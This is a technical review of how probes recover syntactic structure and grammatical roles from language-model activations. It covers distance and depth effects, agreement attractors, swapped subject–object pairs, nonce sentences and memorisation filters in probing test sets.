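On the treebank sentences, accuracy falls as linear distance grows and as the head of the link gets deeper. For heads at depth 10, the trained probe does about as well as untrained distances between the model's raw activations. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context, makes little or no difference. To separate these factors, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict which true links the probe would find. Distance and depth were the most useful predictors, and the surprisal of either word had a weaker and less consistent effect. They infer that the probes should do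 better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep ones. Sentences made of invented words test this prediction more directly.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) confirmed the distance effect on five other models, from BERT's base version to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. In all five, accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then almost levels off. They also scored 42 grammatical relations separately. Three properties of a relation explain 74% of the variation in BERT's scores: its average log distance, the spread of those distances, and how varied its head words are. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the typical distance lowers a relation's score by about 17 points, other things equal.

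Their result is relevant to a weakness of the arc-length split, where the training set of adjacent words may contain very few examples of some labels. A structural probe is trained without labels, and it still does worse as distance grows. But distance does not explain all of the difficulty. Adverbial clauses (*the cookies burned because I forgot them*) are among the hardest cases for the probe and passive auxiliaries are among the easiest, although the two are about equally common in the corpus. The score also falls when head words are more varied, so vocabulary matters in that respect, even if the predictability of the individual word does not.

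The generated sentences show the distance effect without competing nouns. With only adverbs in the gap, accuracy falls by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 at a distance of just three words. The Polar Probe loses accuracy more slowly, perhaps because its stricter training goal makes it rely less on surface cues. Kunz and Kuhlmann's labelling probe lost only about 5 points on long arcs when its training data included them. The models and data differ, but the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A labelling probe is given the two linked words, however far apart they are, whereas a structural probe has to pick them out from all the other pairs.

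To test depth, Diego-Simón and colleagues looked at the innermost subject and verb in centre-embedded sentences, which are adjacent however many nestings surround them. Accuracy falls as the nestings increase. The raw activations do as well as the trained probes here, so deep links are hard to read from the vectors, but there is no evidence that training a probe helps. Within a single centre-embedded sentence, the pattern reverses. The probe finds *fox* and *protects* more often than *mouse* and *moves* because *fox* and *protects* are adjacent, even though *protects* is four links further from the root.

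In right-branching sentences, accuracy declines with depth but recovers towards the end, which gives a U-shaped curve. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this to how people recall the first and last items of a list best. A simpler explanation may be that a clause at either end of a sentence has competing words on only one side.

### One prepositional phrase is enough

The mistakes on *The mouse by the cat moves* are more surprising, because the sentence is short and easy to read, yet wrong parses outnumber correct ones. The probe tends to link the verb to both nouns instead of linking the preposition to its noun.

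Diego-Simón and colleagues mostly score the subject–verb link by itself. A tree that joins *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat* contains that link and counts as a success, so the accuracy on subjects and verbs overstates how often the probe gets the whole structure right.

BERT-large makes the error somewhat less often, which they attribute to its reading in both directions. In Mistral and Llama, the vector for *mouse* can't reflect the verb, because the model computes that vector before reaching *moves*. Adding more prepositional phrases lowers accuracy further in all cases, as one would expect, since they add distance and nouns.

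### A noun that misleads the probe can help the model

Diego-Simón and colleagues then varied the grammatical number of the last attractor. The probe does worse when the attractor matches the subject, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*, than when it does not, as in *The mouse by the cats moves*. The difference is highly significant with one, two or three phrases. The two sentences have the same length and the same tree, so this is also the clearest evidence that competing nouns matter in addition to distance. (In the paper the stated hypothesis is the reverse, that mismatching nouns would confuse the probe. The explanation given for the result fits the data better.)

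In research on verb agreement, a sentence is hard when a noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained a recurrent network to read a sentence up to the verb, such as *The keys to the cabinet*, and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. For singular subjects, the error rate was 0.4% with no noun in between, 0.7% when the last noun in between had the same number as the subject, and 6.5% when it had the opposite number. For plural subjects, the rates were 1%, 1.4% and 5.4%. Linzen and colleagues use *attractor* only for nouns of the opposite number, whereas Diego-Simón and colleagues use it for any noun in between.

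The two results are compatible because the tasks differ.

| Sentence | Choosing the verb form | Linking the verb to its subject |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse by the cat moves | Easier: both nouns call for *moves* | Harder: both nouns fit *moves* |
| The mouse by the cats moves | Harder: the nearest noun calls for *move* | Easier: only *mouse* fits *moves* |

A model predicting the verb in *The mouse by the cat moves* produces the right form even if it takes *cat* for the subject, so the matching noun hides the mistake. A structural probe is given the verb and must choose between the nouns. The verb's number can rule out *cats* as the subject, but not *cat*. Diego-Simón and colleagues' results on ungrammatical sentences are consistent with this explanation. They found more probe errors with ungrammatical verbs than with grammatical ones. The verb fits only the wrong noun in *The mouse by the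 cats move*, and neither noun in *The mouse by the cat move*.

The explanation also fits an earlier success. The blog post about Hewitt and Manning's paper shows four sentences with a singular subject and a growing number of plural nouns before the verb. The probe on BERT-large kept subject and verb close together in all four. The plural nouns all differed from the subject in number, and such nouns turned out in 2025 to be easier for a probe. The post also shows much the same behaviour with an ungrammatical plural verb, which is harder to explain by number, but this is a single illustration and the post's writer left a full study to others.

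A hardness score therefore needs to be *m(e, t)* rather than *m(e)*, where *e* is the example and *t* is the task, because a change of task can reverse which of two examples is harder. Likewise, a test set that is hard for one task may not be hard for another. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses a template that inserts zero to three nouns between subject and verb, all opposite in number to the subject, with 700 sentence pairs for each count. This is a sensible hard set for agreement, but it would test structural probes on the easier kind of competing noun.

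The effect of distance also depends on the task. Linzen and colleagues trained a network directly to predict number, and when no noun stood between subject and verb, it made hardly more errors at a distance of 15 words than at short distances. The structural probe, by contrast, loses 0.4 within three words of adverbs. The network's direct training gave it an advantage, but its task is also easier, because it only has to carry one piece of information forward and nothing in the gap conflicts with it.

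Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared the two kinds of task on the same sentences, using 32 models and BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. On four especially difficult sets of pairs, they checked whether a structural probe found the link between words that determines which sentence is acceptable, and whether the model gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, while two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports a similar result with a probe for acceptability. Overall, in small models, probabilities separate the pairs better than the probe does, but on some BLiMP sets the probe is better in nearly every model.

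How hard a mismatching noun is for the model itself depends on the model and how long it has trained. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed transformers of 14 to 410 million parameters through training. At first, the models nearly always favored *is* over *are*. They then began to match the verb to the nearest noun, so accuracy rose for plural subjects with plural attractors and fell for singular subjects with plural attractors. Later it rose for both. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy mostly improved gradually. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested more recent transformers and found no overall attraction effect in grammatical sentences such as *The slogan on the posters was*.

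### Number information inside a recurrent network

Agreement experiments on a model's output do not show what its vectors contain. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) examined the vectors with diagnostic classifiers, another name for probes. Each probe predicts from a single vector whether the main verb is singular or plural. The model was a two-layer LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, that other researchers had trained to predict the next word. Giulianelli and colleagues too use "attractors" only for opposite-number nouns. They call nouns of the same number as the subject "helpful nouns", although these nouns harm a structural probe's performance the most.

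Giulianelli and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. They then split the test sentences by whether the language model gave the correct verb form a higher probability. On the memory cell of the second layer, the classifier scored 91% for sentences that the model got right and 65% for those it got wrong, averaged over several distances and attractor positions. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%. The classifier and the model therefore tend to fail on the same sentences, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found a near-random match. The overlap is less surprising here because the classifier's label, the number of the verb, is also what the model has to get right.

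Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each position between subject and verb, on sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. The attractor lowered accuracy only slightly when the model later chose the right verb, but accuracy fell below chance after the attractor when the model chose the wrong one. They interpret this as a loss of the information, but accuracy below 50% on a two-way choice suggests that the vector now encodes the attractor's number. In the sentences where the model chose the wrong verb, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared. These sentences were hard partly because the model encoded the subject poorly, which counting attractors would not detect.

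Finally, just after the subject, they adjusted the network's activations slightly to move the classifier's prediction towards the correct number, then let the network process the rest of the sentence. The network's accuracy at choosing the verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, but on only 41 natural sentences, which means 35 correct answers instead of 32. Nine nonsense variants of each sentence gave better evidence, with accuracy rising from 70.7% to 75.6%, or 18 more correct answers out of 369. The result shows that the network uses the information the classifier detects, although the adjustment is not a practical remedy for agreement errors because it requires knowing the right answer. Diego-Simón and colleagues ran no comparable test, and a tree that a probe recovers may have little to do with how the model predicts words.

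### Generated and naturally occurring sentences

Hard sentences are rare in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues estimated that about 95% of the agreement cases in Wikipedia can be solved from the sequence of nouns alone. They collected 1.35 million cases and reserved 90% of them for testing, so that the test set would contain enough of the less common constructions. A generator can produce as many sentences as needed at every distance, along with the correct tree for each, so nobody has to annotate them.

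Generated sentences can also test constructions that corpora hardly contain. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes how recurrent networks did well on agreement in Wikipedia sentences but poorly on constructed ones such as *The farmer that the parents love swims*. Generated sentences also allow comparisons that natural text almost never supplies. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) built 1,000 triples of questions on the pattern of *What did she see him eat?*, *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?* The tree distance between the pronoun and the last verb is 1 in all three. Yet in 13 models, compared with the first question, the probe predicted a longer distance in the second and a shorter one in the third. Linear distance can't explain the shorter prediction, because the two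 words are adjacent in both the first and the third.

The drawback is that a generator produces only the kinds of sentence its designer thought of. On Wikipedia sentences, the network that Linzen and colleagues trained had an error rate of 3.2% with one attractor and no relative clause, 9.9% when the attractor was in a relative clause that began with a word like *that*, and 25% when this word was missing, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are*. The centre-embedded examples of Diego-Simón and colleagues all include *that*, so their set may leave out the harder version of the construction. Having 80,000 sentences does not help, because they are variations on a few templates, and small error bars mean only that the estimate of accuracy on those templates is precise.

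Generated sentences can also be too strange to be informative. One of the triple nestings in the set is *the teacher that some moms that a tailor that the guests show finds lift stands*. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge that three nestings are unusual and hard to understand. If readers can't parse a sentence, a probe's failure on it is weak evidence about ordinary syntax. The failure on *The mouse by the cat moves* is more informative because people can read that sentence easily. Using templates is apparently less of a problem, since Agarwal and colleagues found that probes trained on newspaper text scored in a similar range on BLiMP's generated sentences.

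The nonsense variants that Giulianelli and colleagues used come from a dataset whose creators replaced the content words in natural sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. This keeps the distances, the tree and the attractors of the original sentence and removes only the usual associations between words. Without any intervention, the model's accuracy was about 7 points lower on these variants than on the originals, so some of its success on natural sentences probably came from which words tend to occur together.

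## Words whose role contradicts their usual one

A reader can understand *The chef chopped the onion* without paying attention to its grammar, because chefs chop and onions don't. *The onion chopped the chef* has the same words, so a reader who ignored their order would still think the chef did the chopping, when only the word order shows that the onion did.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, call the nouns in the second sentence non-prototypical, because their roles differ from the ones the words alone suggest. Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical. The paper cites an experiment in English and Russian in which people correctly guessed which of two nouns was the subject and which the object, without seeing the word order or any context. A probe could do the same by learning that people tend to be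 subjects and things tend to be objects.

An example is hard when a word's usual role conflicts with its role in the sentence. The most-frequent-tag measure uses the same idea, but it finds a word's usual label by counting labels in the training data. Papadimitriou and colleagues use a probe instead, which also covers words that never occur in the training data.

### Sorting nouns by their static embeddings

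They probed the base version of BERT and the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that processes text from left to right, and found similar results for both. The training data consisted of 1,728 nouns from Universal Dependencies treebanks, of which 864 were subjects of a verb with an object and 864 were objects. The probe has one hidden layer of 64 units. It takes the vector of a single noun and outputs the probability that the noun is a subject.

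Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, plus one on the static embeddings before the model adds any information about a word's position. This last probe sorts the test examples. If it gives a noun a probability above 0.5, the noun counts as a prototypical subject, and otherwise as a prototypical object. Written as a hardness score, the rule is

*m(e)* = 1 − *p*

where *p* is the probability that the static probe gives to the noun's gold role. Both thresholds are 0.5. The probabilities in this table are invented.

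| Sentence | Noun | Static probability of subject | Gold role | *m(e)* | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion | chef | 0.9 | subject | 0.1 | easy |
| | onion | 0.2 | object | 0.2 | easy |
| The onion chopped the chef | onion | 0.2 | subject | 0.8 | hard |
| | chef | 0.9 | object | 0.9 | hard |

A hard example can be a natural sentence, such as *The onion made the chef cry*, where both nouns are in non-prototypical roles. The first test set contains only natural sentences. This is the control setup, since the training nouns were not sorted.

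The probes classify prototypical nouns well from layer 0 onward, with about the same accuracy throughout the network. For non-prototypical nouns, the early-layer probes mostly predict the noun's usual role, which is wrong in these sentences. Accuracy on these nouns rises gradually through the first half of the network, and the probes classify them reliably only after the middle layers.

The average hides this rise because most nouns are prototypical. In fact, the static probe's average accuracy is equal to the share of prototypical examples, since an example counts as prototypical exactly when the static probe gets it right. Suppose that this share is 85% (all the figures below are invented):

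| Vectors | Prototypical nouns | Non-prototypical nouns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| A later layer | 95% | 80% | 93% |

A gain of 80 points on the hard set raises the average by just 8 points. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that grammatical role is present almost from the start and that the later layers just refine it.

### How much of the result the sorting rule builds in

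The static probe's 0% in the table is guaranteed, because the rule puts a noun in the hard set only if that probe misclassified it. Low accuracy in the first layers is nearly as predictable, since those vectors still resemble the static embeddings.

The recovery in later layers is the informative result, but a small recovery could come from random variation between probes. A second probe trained on the same static embeddings with a different random seed would classify some nouns with a probability close to 0.5 differently from the first, so it would score above zero on the first probe's failures. It would probably get about half of those borderline nouns right and almost none of the others. Accuracy well above 50% on the whole hard set requires information from the sentence.

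The sorting rule is also only a rough measure of what a word suggests to a reader. The obvious cue to a noun's role is animacy, whether the noun refers to a living thing. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that animacy is difficult to recover reliably from static word embeddings. The hard set may therefore include some nouns in an ordinary role that the static probe misjudged.

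The layer at which the probes recover the role may also be later than the one at which the model first computes it. The probes were trained on ordinary nouns, so at every layer they could avoid most errors by relying on the word itself. Information about the noun's role may already be present in an early layer but have too little influence on the probe's decision to outweigh the word. A probe trained on nouns that occur equally often in both roles could not reduce its errors this way, and it might recover the role earlier.

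### Swapping subject and object

Papadimitriou and colleagues built the second test set by swapping subjects and objects, without using the sorting rule. They searched the treebank for verbs whose subject and object are both nouns, not pronouns. They kept a clause only if both nouns were singular or both were plural, so that the swap would not break agreement with the verb. They also rejected nouns that belong to a compound or a multi-word name, because moving one part would split the expression. They stored each original sentence and its swapped version as a pair.

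The two sentences in a pair contain the same words. A probe given only the noun must assign *onion* the same role in both, so it gets one right and one wrong. So does a probe given all the words in the sentence but not their order. Both probes therefore score exactly 50% over the pairs, regardless of how the static probe would have sorted the nouns.

Without further training, the probes from the first experiment classified both versions with high accuracy in the higher layers. This is the strongest result in the paper, because properties of the nouns alone cannot explain it.

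The paper's random sample of ten shows that the swapped sentences vary in quality and are not all absurd. *A hand raises her girl* is just what the procedure should produce. But the procedure moves only the nouns and leaves their adjectives in place, so one sentence has a moving energy that exchanges "its kinetic body for potential energy". In *When the inches become a few plants tall*, one of the swapped nouns was a measurement instead of an object. *His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy* makes as much sense as the original. None of these flaws lets a probe classify the sentences correctly from the nouns alone, but the garbled sentences probably lower its accuracy.

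The pairs also leave word order as a simple cue. In English, a noun right before a verb is usually its subject, and a noun after the verb is often its object. A probe could use this rule if the vector recorded the neighbouring words. In GPT-2 and other left-to-right models, the vector for the first noun can't reflect the verb that follows it, but the probe can still be right if the vector records that no verb has come yet. Part-of-speech probes raise the same question of whether such rules count as grammar, and researchers disagree about the answer.

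Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, objected that because the swapping was automatic, the results could reflect properties of individual nouns, such as their frequency or animacy. The 50% limit mostly addresses this objection, since a noun's frequency and animacy are the same in both versions. But telling subjects from objects is a narrower skill than using those roles to work out whether an event makes sense.

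Lee and colleagues tested the broader skill with 120 pairs such as *which customer the waitress served* and *which waitress the customer served*. Both nouns refer to people, so animacy doesn't help. Their linear probe uses the vector for *served* to predict whether the verb fits the context. Its accuracy stayed close to chance (50%) on the smallest version of GPT-2 and reached about 70% on larger versions of GPT-2 and BERT. On the large version of RoBERTa, it reached 80 to 90%, but fell from 90% to 70% in the final layers.

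The smallest GPT-2 apparently separates the subject from the object in these sentences. Lee and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the components that set how much each word's vector draws on other words. In the head most focused on subjects, the verb's attention weight was 0.53 on the subject and 0.18 or 0.19 on the object, with almost no difference between plausible and implausible sentences. They concluded that the difficulty probably lies in judging whether the verb fits the roles.

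Another set from the same paper shows a flaw to avoid when building such pairs. It contrasted *The hearty meal was devoured* with *The hearty meal was devouring*, and the probes scored near 100% on every model. But the verb ends in *-ed* in one version and *-ing* in the other, so a probe can tell them apart by the ending alone.

### Scrambling the words

High accuracy on swapped pairs might depend only on a noun's approximate position in the sentence. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. Accuracy stayed steady on prototypical nouns but was close to chance on non-prototypical ones. They concluded that approximate position is not enough.

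However, in short clauses the scrambling destroys the rough word order as well as the fine detail. In a five-word sentence, the rule allows *chopped the onion chef the*, which puts the onion before the chef. Only nouns at least four positions apart are certain to keep their order. The subject and verb are often adjacent, so they can change places even more easily. Reporting the results by the distance between the two nouns would show how much this matters.

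Researchers can also scramble the text that the language model is trained on. Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their structural probe analysis on a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on shuffled sentences, and reproduced none of the results they had found with ordinary models. The two experiments cover different tasks, but both suggest that the information comes from word order and not just from which words occur together.

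### Replacing words with invented ones

Swapping sets a word's meaning against its role, but a test set can also remove the meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) uses Jabberwocky sentences for this, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. These sentences keep their grammatical words and endings, but most content words are replaced with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. *They book the early flight* might become *They plim the dreeb glost*.

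Hall Maudslay and Cotterell started from a database of 358,534 one-syllable pseudowords and used a subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility. They added regular English endings by rule, which gave 1,361 word forms. They then replaced words at random in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank wherever they had a pseudoword with the same detailed grammatical tag. Each sentence keeps its syntax tree, so no new annotation is needed.

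They trained two kinds of probe, a structural probe and a perceptron probe, on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on 1,398 sentences, in both the original and the nonsense version. They scored the structural probe by how well its predicted distances between words correlate with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The perceptron probe learns distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the correct tree, and they scored it by the percentage of correct links. They probed the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

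The perceptron probe's accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. It still beat the baselines on all three models, and on BERT it remained 20.4 points ahead of a probe on static word embeddings combined with position information. The structural probe did worse. One of its baselines ignores the words and predicts the tree made of the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

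Such simple baselines do well partly because the task is small. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, and some of those trees are far more common than others. With directions and the 36 labels of Universal Dependencies, the number rises to just over a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued that the probes use meaning to find links, so the probes' scores are poor evidence about syntax alone. They also argued that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than the models, and they did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. Of the three setups, they used extrapolation without a control. The control would have been a probe also trained on nonsense sentences, but they did not have enough pseudowords to train one.

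Papadimitriou and colleagues object that nonsense sentences are unlike anything the model encountered in training, because their words would hardly ever occur together. A low score could then mean that the model produces poor vectors for strange input, and we would learn little about how it handles normal text. They say their own test sets avoid this problem by using real words in natural combinations. That is true of the non-prototypical nouns in natural sentences and partly true of the swapped pairs, although *A hand raises her girl* is also very unlikely text. The scrambled sentences are open to the same objection.

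Replacing a word with a pseudoword removes grammatical information as well as meaning. *Flight* is usually a noun, but *glost* could be a noun, a verb or an adjective, so the model has to infer its grammatical class from the sentence before it can work out the links. The 15.4 points therefore combine the effects of both losses.

### Real words in nonsensical sentences

A researcher can separate these two losses by building nonsense sentences from real words, as in Noam Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* or the variants that Giulianelli and colleagues used. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) builds such sentences in five languages. Its program replaces a word only with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, it replaces a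 verb that has an object with another verb that can take one. It also adjusts endings and changes *an* to *a* where necessary. English annotators judged 78% of a small sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method that ignored these relations.

The drop was much smaller than with pseudowords. On the English Web Treebank, the share of words whose head the probe identified correctly fell by 3.8 points from 74.2% for a multilingual BERT, and by 3.6 points from 70.9% for RoBERTa-base. The largest drop in any of the five languages was 12.6 points, for a multilingual GPT model on Arabic. Arps and colleagues concluded that the probes learn syntax largely independently of meaning. Scores were lower when replacements were matched by part of speech but not by grammatical relations, so the probes seem to use information about which constructions a word normally appears in.

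Together, the two studies suggest that much of the 15.4-point loss comes from unfamiliar strings and missing grammatical information, and perhaps a quarter from the lack of a sensible meaning. The comparison is rough because the studies use different probes and model versions.

It also qualifies the prediction by Diego-Simón and colleagues that structural probes should perform better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep ones. The ranking may well be right, but they based it on the small effect of unpredictable words in ordinary text. Unlike pseudowords, those words have a known grammatical class.

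### Tests on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either the swapped pairs or the pseudoword test with probes on current models. Some recent work uses similar sentences for other purposes. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models' behaviour on Jabberwocky sentences. The models did better with ordinary hierarchical grammar than with artificial rules based on linear order, although the gap was smaller than with real English words. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name Jabberwocky for sentences in which real words with the same grammatical tag have changed places, so results under this name are not always comparable.

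*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to argument swapping that uses a larger model. It tests BERT, GPT-2 and two models from 2023, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). Its sentences pair nouns that are equally plausible in both roles, as in *The lawyer saved the author*. In all four models, the vector for this sentence was closer to that of *The author saved the lawyer*, which reverses the meaning, than to that of *The author was saved by the lawyer*, which keeps it. Human participants judged the sentence with the same meaning to be more similar.

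Denning and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to decide whether the same person performed the action in two sentences. They used 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions and always tested on two constructions absent from the training data. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for chance. A classifier that used the weights from a single attention head in BERT reached 79%.

The tasks are different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the swapped-pair result. Papadimitriou and colleagues gave the probe the noun's own vector and used it to predict only the noun's grammatical role. Denning and colleagues used one vector for the whole sentence, and grammatical role wasn't enough for their passive sentences, because the subject of a passive is not the one who acts. Comparing two sentences is also difficult for a linear classifier. Suppose a sentence vector contains a number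 that is +1 when the lawyer acts and −1 when the author does. Subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's gives 0 for a matching pair and +2 or −2 for a reversed one, depending on which sentence comes first. No single cutoff separates 0 from both. Unless the order of subtraction depends on the roles, the classifier could miss information that a probe on single sentences would find.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses passive sentences to separate a word's role from its position, which the swapped pairs don't do. Its probe gives each word in the vocabulary a probability, and the score is the log of the ratio of *doctor*'s probability to *lawyer*'s. A positive score means the probe gives *doctor* a higher probability than *lawyer* of being the one who acts.

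| Sentence | Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | acts | first | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | acts | second | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | undergoes the action | first | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | undergoes the action | second | −2.38 |

The sign is right in all four cases, whatever the position. If the logarithm is natural, *doctor* is thousands of times as probable as *lawyer* when the doctor acts, but *lawyer* is only about 3 to 11 times as probable as *doctor* when the lawyer acts. The paper attributes this asymmetry to greater confidence in naming the person who acts than in rejecting the other one, and removes it by comparing paired sentences. The asymmetry may also arise because doctors usually do the treating, so the last two sentences conflict with what the words suggest.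 Replacing *treated* with a verb that fits lawyers better, such as *sued*, would show whether the bias towards *doctor* depends on the verb.

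## Examples that a cheaper predictor cannot answer

Papadimitriou and colleagues sorted nouns by whether a probe on static embeddings got their role right. The same method works with any predictor that has no access to the property under test. The researcher runs this cheap predictor on the test set and keeps only the examples it gets wrong. As a hardness score, the rule is

*m(e)* = 0 if the cheap predictor gives the gold label of *e*, otherwise 1

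The lookup table of most common tags is a predictor of this kind. The method doesn't require a theory of what makes a sentence difficult, so it also suits tasks where arc length and depth are poor measures of difficulty, such as recognising company names. Its weakness is that the hard set depends on which predictor the researcher picks.

### Removing what a probe could have memorised

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) applied the method to 17 test sets from earlier probing studies. The sets cover ten tasks: part-of-speech tagging, named entities, coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), dependency labelling, dependency detection, constituents, chunking (splitting a sentence into short phrases), semantic roles, finer-grained "proto-roles" (such as whether a participant is aware of the event), and relations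 between two nouns.

In every task, the probe receives one or two spans, each of one or more consecutive words, and outputs a label. A span's vector is the average of its words' vectors in the top layer, and a pair's vector is the average of its two span vectors. Ray Choudhury and Kalra used the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, along with a random encoder for each. They trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer of 1,024 units.

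Many test items also occur in the training data. If *Google* has the label "organisation" wherever it occurs, a probe can memorise the answer, and any vector that identifies the word is good enough. The paper defines three memorisation rules:

- Exact memorisation covers a test item if the same span, or pair of spans, occurs in the training data and has only one label.
- Frequency memorisation covers an item if it occurs in the training data, perhaps with several labels, and a guess that follows the frequencies of those labels is correct.
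- Uniform memorisation is a baseline for the frequency rule. It gives every label the same chance.

Suppose the training data labels *Google* as an organisation eight times and gives it no entity label twice, where the text means the search engine. The exact rule doesn't cover *Google*. The frequency rule guesses "organisation" with probability 0.8, and the uniform rule does so with probability 0.5 if it chooses between only those two options.

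The published coverage figures don't quite match these definitions. The frequency rule should cover at least as many items as the exact rule, because a span with only one label in training should get that label under both. But on the tagging set from the English Web Treebank, the frequency rule covers 42.85% of items and the exact rule covers 89.73%, and the paper gives no explanation. The main results use the exact rule, and the table shows its coverage for seven of the sets, followed by accuracy on the remaining items.

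| Test set | Covered by exact rule | BERT, linear | Random, linear | BERT, hidden layer | Random, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging (English Web Treebank) | 89.73% | 79.74% | 25.93% | 79.93% | 31.48% |
| Named entities (CoNLL 2003) | 86.87% | 87.96% | 54.26% | 86.6% | 57.34% |
| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62.17% | 78.58% | 33.59% | 86.85% | 44.12% |
| Dependency detection (English Web Treebank) | 42.44% | 66.54% | 62.66% | 79.26% | 72.65% |
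| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32.07% | 67.79% | 44.45% | 80.26% | 51.06% |
| Definite pronouns | 28.98% | 48.37% | 49.70% | 59.94% | 49.7% |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3.35% | 55.10% | 22.39% | 65.04% | 26.01% |

Coverage is high for single words and low for pairs of nouns, because the same pair rarely appears twice. On 11 of the 17 sets, the random encoder loses a larger share of its accuracy than the trained model when the filter removes the memorisable items. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that probes on random encoders depend more on memorisation. They also argued that the test sets largely explain why earlier studies found trained and random encoders scoring alike.

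The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The paper reports each loss as a percentage of the original accuracy, so the unfiltered scores can be calculated. For the linear probe on the web treebank's tagging set, these are about 94.4% for BERT and 63.5% for the random encoder. The filter widened the gap from 31 points to 54, but the gap was already clear without it. On the relation set, the gap is about 33 points with or without the filter, because the filter removes almost nothing. The filter doesn't turn a negligible gap into a clear one on any of the seven sets in the table. The earlier studies that found similar scores used other encoders and probes, which could matter as much as the repeated items.

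The definite pronoun task is to decide, for example, whether *it* refers to *the plate* in *The waiter dropped the plate because it was hot*. With a linear probe, BERT and the random encoder both score near 50%. Both also scored near 50% before filtering, so memorisation can't explain the result. The probe's input may partly explain it. The input is the average of two vectors, so a linear probe adds a score for the pronoun to a score for the noun, and it can't detect whether the two match unless one of the vectors already encodes the answer. With a hidden layer added to the probe, BERT reaches 59.94% while the random encoder stays at 49.7%. BERT's improvement is only modest evidence, because RoBERTa gets just 51.63% with the same probe and the training set has only 1,787 examples.

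Filtering can also change the mix of labels, and a filtered set can look easy just because one label dominates it. In the OntoNotes coreference set, 78.33% of the test pairs do not refer to the same thing, and a linear probe's accuracy rose after filtering. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra resampled the set so that both answers were equally common, accuracy fell, and it fell more for the random encoders than for the trained ones.

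They drew a further conclusion about minimum description length, an alternative measure that counts the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe. For a simple probe with *p* parameters and a large number *n* of examples, the total is roughly

−log P(labels | fitted probe) + (*p*/2) log *n*

The second term, the penalty for complexity, is the same for a trained and a random encoder, so it cancels when the two are compared. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore doubt that the measure is needed for large datasets. But the first term can still separate two encoders with the same accuracy if one gives the correct labels a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.51, so their argument doesn't show that accuracy is enough.

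### Unseen spans and ambiguous spans

By its definition, the exact rule leaves two main kinds of item in the hard set. Unseen spans never occur in the training data. Ambiguous spans occur there with more than one label. (A few others had one label in training and have a different one in the test data.)

Kunz and Kuhlmann's tag scores mix the same two kinds of examples. For an unseen word such as *flights*, BERT's vector probably resembles those of other plural nouns, but a random encoder gives the word arbitrary numbers, so the probe can use only the neighbouring words or guess a common tag. BERT can therefore outscore the random encoder on unseen words through knowledge of vocabulary, which its static embeddings also contain. Tagging an ambiguous word such as *book* also requires context.

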